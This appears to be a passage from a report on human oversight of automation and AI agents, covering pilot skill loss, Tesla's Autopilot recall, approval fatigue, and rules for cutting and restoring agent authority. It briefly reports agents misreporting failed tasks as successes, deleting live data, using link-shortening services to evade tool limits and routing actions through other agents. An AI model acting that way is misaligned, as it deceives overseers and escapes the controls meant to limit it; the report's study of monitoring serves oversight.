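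When the computer was navigating, pilots reported thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time, compared with 5% when they navigated manually. Those whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. Inattention may have eroded their skills, or less skilled pilots may be more easily distracted. The experiment can't show how much skill the pilots had lost to automation, because nobody had tested them before they came to rely on it. It does show that thousands of hours in the cockpit don't guarantee that a pilot can manage without the computers.

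The FAA has advised airlines to let pilots fly manually more often. The simulator results support this, but they also suggest that turning off the autopilot is not enough. Eleven of the 16 pilots already turned it off at least sometimes, but only two also turned off the steering display. Flying by hand with that display mainly exercises the skills that pilots had kept. To maintain their other skills, they would also have to practise navigating without the computer and diagnosing unfamiliar faults.

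### Tesla's attention warnings

Drivers using Tesla's Autopilot, which combines Autosteer with a cruise control that responds to traffic, have a similar monitoring job but far less training. In its December 2023 recall, Tesla tried to get drivers to supervise the system better through stronger warnings and week-long suspensions.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) explains why the regulator wanted a remedy. The agency had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. Records for 109 of these were good enough to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. It would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those 59. In 82% of incidents where investigators could tell how the driver responded, the driver braked less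 than a second before impact or not at all.

The drivers in these crashes had satisfied Tesla's attention checks, so passing the checks was poor evidence of attention. The crashes don't show how often Autopilot drivers stop watching the road, because drivers who saw a hazard and braked in time didn't crash and so weren't reviewed.

In another 111 crashes, drivers had apparently taken over the steering without realising it, because turning the wheel had switched off the automatic steering while the cruise control kept the car moving. In the group that NHTSA studied most closely, 43 of 55 crashed within five seconds.

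The recall offered a setting that turns off cruise control along with the automated steering, so the car slows noticeably. But NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) says the setting was off by default on cars already on the road, and that drivers could change it while driving. The regulator had also found 20 crashes in cars with the update, including nine frontal collisions and five crashes involving unnoticed handovers. When its testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do "the least possible remedy".

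NHTSA cannot judge from twenty crashes alone whether the recall made a difference. It would also need to know how far people had driven on Autopilot with and without the update. It asked Tesla for those figures, but NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024) records that the company requested confidentiality for its entire first response.

By January 2026, almost 99% of the recalled cars had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). There is no public sign that the regulator has closed its inquiry into whether the update works. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that NBC News found 43 videos of people apparently asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. Some of these drivers may have been using Full Self-Driving, a more capable system that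 also requires an attentive driver. The videos don't show how common sleeping at the wheel is, but they are further reason to doubt that the warnings keep drivers alert.

NHTSA is investigating Full Self-Driving separately. It found that in some crashes in poor visibility, the system either did not detect that its cameras were impaired or warned the driver too late to react. Stronger warnings can't help if the system doesn't detect that the driver needs to take over.

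NHTSA's closing summary of its first investigation described a mismatch between a "weak driver engagement system" and Autopilot's "permissive operating capabilities". The recall mostly addressed the weak engagement system. Tesla could also have made Autopilot less permissive, for example by blocking it on roads with cross traffic, so that safety depended less on the driver's attention.

### How closely people watch AI agents

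People who approve an AI agent's actions often have more time than a driver, but they don't necessarily use it. In Yan's 2026 experiment, people who had to approve every action let through about 40% of the actions that went beyond what they had asked for. Records of real use are less helpful for judging how carefully people check, because they include when someone clicked but not whether they read what they were approving.

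People appear to be less involved when agents do harder work. Anthropic's February 2026 study estimated that a person had some part in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Complex tasks have more steps, which makes approving each one less practical. The true figures may be lower, because the AI that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

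Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in about a third of their interruptions of Claude Code, so some people are following the work. But by early January 2026, the longest uninterrupted runs, about one in a thousand, lasted more than 45 minutes, which is longer than the half-hour that Bainbridge says people can watch an uneventful display.

Anthropic argues that rules requiring approval of every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company sells these agents and benefits when customers find them convenient, but Yan's results also give reason to doubt such rules. Anthropic's evidence comes mainly from software, where a developer can run the code to see whether it works. It may not apply in medicine or law, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it.

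It is harder to tell from usage data whether developers are losing skill. In a later study, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, about half a normal working week. That figure doesn't show whether they have forgotten anything, and some may be learning from the tool. If programming resembles flying, developers would keep the ability to write familiar code longer than the ability to trace a fault through a large system. A company could test this by giving its developers a realistic fault to repair without the agent, ideally before they start to rely on it and again a year later.

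### When human approval makes things worse

A reviewer who catches some errors and causes no new ones makes a system safer if nothing else changes, but often something does. Suppose an agent can pay up to £100 without approval, and one payment in 100 is wrong and loses the full £100. The average loss is £1 per payment. Reassured by a new reviewer who catches 60% of the errors, the company raises the limit to £1,000. Now only 4 payments in 1,000 go wrong, but if each still loses the full limit, the average loss rises to £4.

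Checking also takes effort away from other work. Bainbridge cited a 1980 study in which people performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. The approval rule reported at Amazon, which the company denies imposing, could have left senior engineers less time for their own work. Compulsory approval can also delay urgent action, as it could have for Patriot crews facing ballistic missiles.

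Five conditions determine whether a person can usefully approve an action or take over:

| What the person needs | A case where it was missing | A way to check for it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | PocketOS's agent deleted live data in about nine seconds | Compare how fast the agent can do damage with how fast staff respond in a drill |
| Information | Flight 447's crew had no clear message that the speed readings disagreed | See whether reviewers can find a planted error using only what is on their screens |
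| Competence | Only one of Casner and colleagues' 16 pilots navigated without a significant error | Have reviewers handle some cases without the agent |
| A manageable volume | A Citigroup trader dismissed a pop-up containing hundreds of warnings | Divide the time available by the number of decisions |
| Power to refuse | Robodebt officers reportedly could not check debts against evidence already supplied | Follow up refusals to see whether managers respected them |

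Strength in one condition doesn't make up for weakness in another. For example, more time would not have helped a Robodebt officer who was not allowed to look at the evidence.

Competence also becomes harder to maintain as an agent improves. A reviewer who checks 200 proposals a day sees ten errors a day if one in 20 is wrong, and so stays in practice. If one in 1,000 is wrong, the reviewer sees one error a week, after approving about 999 correct proposals. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training people.

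### Practice, samples and fewer approvals

The evidence is mixed on whether drills prepare people to take over. In the simulator study, pilots who said they sometimes practised puzzling instrument faults in airline training did no better than the others. The researchers suggest that the training may cover only a few familiar failures. With 16 pilots, the study could easily have missed a real benefit. Still, the result is a reason to vary drills and measure whether people improve. Bainbridge similarly argued that nobody can rehearse an unknown fault, so training should teach general ways of solving problems.

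Drills should also come without much warning. French inspectors rarely saw poor flying on check flights, according to the BEA, because crews knew what the inspectors expected and generally did it. If an office practices working without its AI agents for only one afternoon, scheduled for a quiet day, it will learn little about how staff would cope during a busy period.

Regular manual work may be better than an occasional drill. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. A company could have a clerk decide one invoice in 20 before seeing the agent's answer. This would keep the clerk in practice and show how often the clerk and the agent disagree. No published trial has shown how much manual work is enough.

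Sampling lets reviewers examine a few actions properly instead of glancing at all of them. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, ten of them wrong, and a reviewer checks 50 at random each day and spots every error among them. The reviewer has about a 40% chance of finding an error on the first day and about a 92% chance within five days, but 95% of the wrong actions would go unchecked. Sampling therefore works well for finding an agent's recurring faults when its mistakes are minor or reversible, but reviewers can't rely on it to stop a single disastrous action.

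A person's prior approval is still valuable for those actions, and there may be few enough of them to examine carefully. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as Anthropic estimated, an agent taking 1,000 actions a day would need about eight approvals. But a harmful action mislabelled as routine would never reach the reviewer. Asking people less often also does not guarantee that they will pay closer attention, as Yan's participants with standing rules showed.

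Agents can also ask for help. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is encouraging, but Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments. An agent also has no reason to ask for help with an error it hasn't detected.

Unlike an airliner in flight, many office agents can just stop. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, because nobody has to take over in a hurry. But work still piles up while the agent is stopped. If an agent does the work of ten clerks and the company has kept two, every day without the agent adds eight clerk-days to the backlog. Before the company lets the other eight go, it should know how many days without the agent it can tolerate.

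Some failures happen too fast for even a well-trained person to respond. Bainbridge argued that a plant that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. By the same reasoning, having an employee watch an agent does not justify letting it take actions that could ruin the company within seconds.

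## What should trigger a reduction, and when should authority be restored?

A trigger is a condition that a company sets in advance for reducing an agent's authority. Suppose a security agent disconnects computers that appear to be infected, and twice in three months it disconnects a healthy one. Under the sample rules in the *Security Autonomy Matrix*, a template for recording what security agents may do, a person would then have to approve each disconnection. Software should make the first reduction when the signal is clear and delay is harmful. People should decide how much further to reduce the agent's authority and whether to restore it after a fault.

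### Four kinds of trigger

An invoice agent might lose authority for any of these reasons:

| Trigger | Example | Immediate response | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hard limit crossed | Payments pass the daily total | Software blocks further payments | Whether the limit was sensible |
| A failure rate that has risen | Wrong payments go from 1 to 5 in 1,000 | Software sends larger payments to a clerk | Whether the agent or its work has changed |
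| A serious or repeated failure of one type | The agent pays a second fake supplier | Staff stop payments to new suppliers | How far the cause extends |
| Lost grounds for trust | Logs are missing, someone withholds a report, or the model changes | Software requires approval if logs stop or the model changes | Whether the remaining evidence is reliable |

Hard limits, such as those that trigger trading halts, suit automatic action because software can measure the quantity without anyone having to interpret it. The response to a serious failure is harder to automate. Shajari (2026) suggests in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* that one credible, severe event may justify an immediate cut in authority, while an isolated minor anomaly may only need investigating. For example, an agent that reverses a decision may have found new information.

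Repeated failures of one type matter even when the overall rate is low, as with Waymo's entries into construction zones. But someone has to recognise that the failures are related. A fake invoice and a fraudulent change of bank details may look like separate problems in an error report, even though the agent trusted an unverified email in both cases.

A company can lose its reason to trust an agent even if no failure is known. If the agent's log stops at noon, nobody can tell whether the afternoon's work was sound. But Khan and K S estimate that 23.4% of the code-editing episodes they studied ended without an independent check after the last edit, so cutting authority after every missing check would make coding agents almost unusable. Missing evidence about payments or deletions is a better trigger. When people withhold evidence, as Cruise allegedly did, managers have to judge whether they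 can believe the rest of what those people say.

The *Security Autonomy Matrix* reopens the decision about an agent's authority when the agent's model changes significantly. It also gives every permission an expiry date, after which a person must approve the agent's actions until someone renews the permission. The expiry date helps when nobody notices a trigger event.

Groups of agents need their own triggers. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) recommends watching for conflicting instructions and failed handovers between agents, because their joint behaviour can deteriorate while each agent seems to work normally.

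### A running test for a rising failure rate

A threshold such as "two false disconnections in a quarter" is easy to apply but doesn't account for how much work the agent did. Two errors are alarming in 20 disconnections but may be acceptable in 2,000. A running score, which statisticians call a cumulative sum or CUSUM, accounts for the volume of work.

Suppose a company accepts one wrong payment in 1,000 and wants to find out quickly if the rate reaches five in 1,000. A failure is five times as likely at the bad rate as at the acceptable one, and a clean run is very slightly less likely. The score changes by the logarithm of that ratio:

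Failure: ln(0.005 / 0.001) = +1.61

Clean run: ln(0.995 / 0.999) = −0.004

The score cannot fall below zero, and an alarm sounds when it reaches 4. If the score is zero when the agent makes a wrong payment, it rises to 1.61. After 120 clean payments it has dropped to 1.13, and a second error raises it to 2.74. Another 60 clean payments lower it to 2.50, and a third error raises it to 4.11, which triggers the alarm. If the score starts at zero, three errors within about 200 payments trigger the alarm. After a single error, it takes about 400 clean payments for the score to return to zero.

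The floor at zero stops a good record from hiding a new fault. Without it, 10,000 clean payments would lower the score to about −40, and the alarm would not go off until the agent had made at least 28 errors.

A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real problem. For independent runs, the averages are roughly:

| Threshold | Quickest route to an alarm | Runs between false alarms, at 1 failure in 1,000 | Runs before an alarm, at 5 failures in 1,000 |
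|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 failures within 55 runs | 12,000 | 640 |
| 4 | 3 failures within 200 runs | 35,000 | 890 |
| 5 | 4 failures within 360 runs | 100,000 | 1,140 |

Each point added to the threshold roughly triples the time between false alarms and delays detection by about 250 runs, during which an agent at the bad rate makes one or two more errors. If those errors do little harm, a high threshold is the better choice. If one of them could be ruinous, the company needs a hard limit instead, because the score changes only after something has gone wrong.

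The company also has to learn about failures promptly. If suppliers take a month to report wrong payments, the alarm comes a month late. Complaints may also miss most failures, as appeals did in the benefits cases. The agent's own reports are no more reliable. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 361 computer tasks. The agent failed 71 of them, claiming success at the end of 64 and never reporting a failure.

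Kumar and colleagues then monitored each task with a running score based on signs of trouble such as unusual screen changes, the amount of text the agent produced, and phrases like "going in circles". With a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 10% of successful runs, the monitor caught 42% of failures, typically 31 steps before the agent finished. Allowing false alarms in up to 20% of successful runs raised this to 56%. When an alarm brought in a stronger model to plan the rest of the task, the number of fully completed tasks rose from 290 to 305. The monitor still missed many failures, especially quick ones that left few signs of trouble.

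### How large the first cut should be

A reduction should cover every action the fault could affect. When staff don't yet know the cause, they may have to start with a broad reduction and narrow it as they learn more, as Anthropic did with its halted evaluations.

Giving an agent a separate permission for each type of action makes it easier to reduce only part of its authority. The *Security Autonomy Matrix* has separate permissions for reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting. In one example, an agent may switch off unused firewall rules without approval but needs approval to delete them. After the first outage traced to this work, it would also need approval to switch them off, but it could still read the rules and suggest changes.

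Lowering an agent's payment limit can reduce losses while people investigate a fault. If an agent makes 1,000 payments a day of up to £100 each, and five are wrong, it can lose up to £500 a day. Suppose the limit is cut to £20 and clerks take over the 200 payments above it. The agent still makes 800 payments a day. If the fault is equally common among them, four will be wrong, and the most it can lose falls to £80 a day.

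Some failures don't call for a reduction in authority. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends first asking the agent to examine its error and try again, or restarting it from the point of failure with corrected information. That is sensible for an error such as a broken spreadsheet formula. But if an agent has exceeded its permissions, the company should restrict it before any retry, because a retry gives it another chance to exceed them.

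### Stopping without adding harm

Halting an agent partway through a task can itself cause harm. If an agent moving customer records between databases deletes some from the old one before copying them to the new one, a monitor that halts it between those steps could leave customers without records. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends circuit breakers that interrupt an agent's sequence of actions when something looks wrong. Its example is an agent managing a patient's treatment, where irreversible consequences can build up step by step. But stopping a treatment halfway could also hurt the patient. On the 737 MAX, the switches that stopped the faulty software also disconnected the pilots' electric trim.

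A company should decide in advance where each kind of task can safely stop. An agent that has taken money from one account should normally finish crediting the other before it stops. An agent that is wrongly deleting files should stop immediately, because every further step does more damage. If an agent controls something that needs constant attention, a fallback has to be running before the agent stops.

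It helps to save the state of the work at regular points. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes a monitor that raises an alarm partway through a task and returns the agent to a saved checkpoint before the agent delivers its answer. This form of reverting cannot recall an email or payment already sent.

Staff also have to find out what the agent did before it stopped. In Khan and K S's records, 40 of the 3,548 file changes that agents requested never took effect. A log that recorded only the requests would make all of them look complete. After halting a payment agent, staff should check its log against the bank's records before they repeat or reverse anything.

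### Closing every route to the same action

An agent that loses a tool may be able to get the same result another way. In one of the cases that Anthropic disclosed in October, Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. A company that withdraws a tool should check for other ways to get the same result, including spare credentials, scheduled jobs and approvals that the agent already holds.

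An agent can also get around a restriction through other agents. The *Security Autonomy Matrix* says that an agent allowed to draft emails but not send them must not gain that power by passing the draft to an agent that can. It also recommends giving an agent a separate identity for each line of work. If one identity holds all the permissions, the agent can use the broadest of them in all of its work.

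Closing these routes takes time. Under the template, a company would measure how long staff take to reopen the decision after a trigger event, and how long they then take to change the software settings. A lag of days may be tolerable, according to the template, depending on the possible damage. For an agent that makes 1,000 payments a day, a three-day lag means 3,000 payments under authority the company has decided to withdraw.

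### Narrowing access during a task

In *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*, Abdo (2026) announced Microsoft controls that can adjust an agent's access while it is working. An agent may start a legitimate task, then read untrusted material or stray from its assignment. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (2026) reports that the agent could then lose permission to change data but still be able to read it, or need a person's approval for consequential actions. At the highest risk levels, a company could isolate or stop the agent. The agent can never have more access than the employee who sponsors it.

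These steps are gentler than a shutdown, so a company can take them on weaker evidence. They still depend on software scoring the risk accurately, and a false alarm could remove write access halfway through a database change. The company also has to know which agents it has. Microsoft's software can find 60 types of agent running on employees' computers, but it detects them by their activity, so it could miss an agent that has been installed but not yet used.

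### Authority that follows the evidence

Shajari's November 2026 proposal would adjust authority continuously. The owner first sets a ceiling that the agent can never exceed. The software then calculates how much authority, up to that ceiling, the current evidence supports under the company's policy.

The proposal distinguishes whether evidence is valid from whether it applies. If a trading agent passed its tests in calm markets and prices then swing wildly, the test results are still valid but no longer apply to the agent's current work. Its authority therefore shrinks, even though the agent has not changed. Likewise, after an update to the model or its surrounding software, the agent keeps only the authority that evidence about the new version supports.

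Each change in authority also gets a new number. The software attaches the current number to every action it approves, and a checkpoint rejects the action if that number is out of date. This stops a queued order from going through under an old limit.

Shajari ran 48 tests of a trading agent connected to a simulated broker. When the market moved from familiar to unfamiliar conditions, the agent's order limit fell from $10,000 to $1,000. It also lost permission to trade live and could only propose practice orders for a person to approve. When the market returned to normal, the agent regained its authority. The checkpoint blocked an order that had been approved before a cut in authority, and a change to the dashboard's colour theme correctly had no effect. Under a more tolerant policy, the same evidence left the agent with a $5,000 limit and permission to trade live, so people still have to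 decide how much risk to accept.

The tests are good evidence that the software follows its written rules, but weak evidence that it would prevent losses. Shajari told the software that the market was unfamiliar, and recognising this would be much harder in practice. Shajari did not test cuts in authority prompted by the agent's own behaviour, or a gradual increase in authority from a low starting point. The checkpoint also cannot recall an order sent to the broker before the cut.

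Restoring authority automatically made sense in this example because the cause of the reduction lay outside the agent, and the old evidence applied again once the market calmed down. If a fault in the agent had caused the reduction, a calm market would not show that the fault had been fixed.

### What to show before restoring authority

After a fault, staff should first try to reproduce it, because if they can't make the agent fail in the same way, they can't tell whether a repair works. Finding the cause can be difficult. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* cites work in which attempts to trace failures identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the responsible step only 14.2%.

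Checking the repair of an intermittent fault takes many repeat tests. If the old version failed in one of every 20 replays, one clean replay of the repaired version is almost no evidence that the repair worked. It takes 59 replays, all clean, to cut the chance of missing an unchanged fault to 5%.

The repair then has to work on variants of the original failure. Waymo's June update did not prevent its cars from entering construction zones again in November. If the agent paid an invoice twice because the second copy had a slightly different number, staff should also test copies with a different date, currency or file format. They should rerun ordinary invoices too, in case the agent now rejects legitimate ones.

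When nobody can find the cause of a failure, or there are too many variants to test, a limit on the damage a system can do is a sounder basis for restoring its authority than a promise that it will behave better. The return of the 737 MAX and the restart of Anthropic's tests both relied on such limits.

Someone independent should review the evidence, because the team that lost the agent usually wants it back. Shajari would let an agent request more authority but not judge its own case, and would use evidence from sources such as protected logs, hidden tests and human reviewers. The *Security Autonomy Matrix* leaves the decision to the person accountable for the agent's actions. That person has a reason to be careful but may be under pressure to clear a backlog. An outside reviewer's veto, as in the refund example, is also useful here for powers that could do serious harm.

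Authority should then return in steps, starting with small or reversible actions. The company can temporarily make the running score more sensitive by starting it at 2 instead of zero. With a threshold of 4, two failures in the first 300 runs would set off the alarm. The length of each step should depend on how much work the agent does. The template suggests that three months of accurate disconnections could justify letting a security agent act alone within set limits. But if the agent made only 60 disconnections in that time, its true error rate could still be about 5% even if all of them were accurate.

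If the same failure returns, staff should assume that their diagnosis was wrong or incomplete and ask for stronger evidence before restoring authority again. Some authority should never be restored, particularly if simpler software can do the job or nobody can limit the damage.

### The cost of cutting too readily

Withdrawing authority helps only if the replacement does less harm. Suppose an invoice agent normally makes one error in 1,000 payments, but would make five if it had a fault. An alarm sounds, and the company could hand the work to clerks while it investigates. Let g be the agent's normal error rate, b its rate with the fault, h the clerks' rate and P the chance that the fault is real. If all errors cost the same, handing over the work reduces the expected harm when:

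P × (b − h) > (1 − P) × (h − g)

The left side is the harm avoided if the fault is real, and the right side is the harm added if it is not. The condition simplifies to:

P > (h − g) / (b − g)

| Clerks' errors per 1,000 payments | How likely the fault must be to justify a handover |
|---|---|
| 2 | More than 25% |
| 3 | More than 50% |
| 4 | More than 75% |
| 6 | A handover always adds errors |

An alarm alone may not make a fault likely enough to justify reducing the agent's authority. At 1,000 payments a day, a running score with a threshold of 4 gives about ten false alarms a year. If the agent develops a real fault twice a year, only about one alarm in six is genuine. Suppose clerks who make three errors in 1,000 take over for ten days after every alarm. Each handover prevents 20 errors if the alarm is genuine but adds 20 if it is false, so the policy causes many more errors than it prevents.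 Raising the threshold to 5 makes more than a third of alarms genuine, but at least half must be genuine for a ten-day handover to break even.

A short, partial restriction is a better first response. Clerks could take over the larger payments for an hour while someone examines the errors behind the alarm. If the errors share a cause, the agent is much more likely to have a fault, and a longer handover may be justified. If they look unrelated, the agent can resume handling the larger payments.

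The errors may also differ in cost. If a faulty agent sends large sums to one fraudster while clerks make small typing mistakes, the company should multiply each error rate by its average loss per error. Clerks who suddenly inherit 1,000 payments a day may also make more errors than usual. In other settings, the replacement can itself be dangerous. For example, robotaxi passengers may switch to human drivers, who may crash more often.

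Rabanser and colleagues point out that false alarms also erode users' trust. Staff who have seen ten needless interruptions may dismiss the eleventh alarm or ask for a threshold so high that the monitor is useless.

### When reporting a failure costs you the agent

If every incident report leads to a cut in an agent's authority, a team that depends on the agent has a reason to hide the agent's failures. Suppose the team loses the agent for five days when it reports an incident. If managers discover one in five hidden incidents and suspend the agent for ten days each time, a team that hides an incident loses an average of two days, so staff who care only about keeping the agent will hide it. At that rate of discovery, the suspension would have to exceed 25 days before reporting became the better choice. If random checks found half of the hidden incidents, a suspension of more than ten days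 would be enough.

Companies can also reduce the consequences of reporting a problem. A prompt, complete report might lead to a brief restriction on one kind of action, while concealment leads to a much broader one. An honest report should still lead to some restriction, because the hazard is the same whoever reported it. Managers can impose that restriction without penalising the person who spoke up.

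Rabanser and colleagues propose a shared database of agent failures, modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots and others report problems to NASA rather than to the aviation regulator. Entries would record the type, severity and cause of each failure and the conditions in which it happened. Such a database could help companies find faults they share, as Anthropic did after OpenAI disclosed its incident in July. Anthropic then urged other AI developers to search their own records.

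Publicly disclosing incidents can still hurt a company. Fortune covered OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures under the headline *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). A developer that never searched its records would have had nothing to disclose, so customers and regulators who compare companies by the number of incidents they report will favour those that look least carefully. A fairer comparison would also consider how many records each company searched and whether outsiders could check the search.
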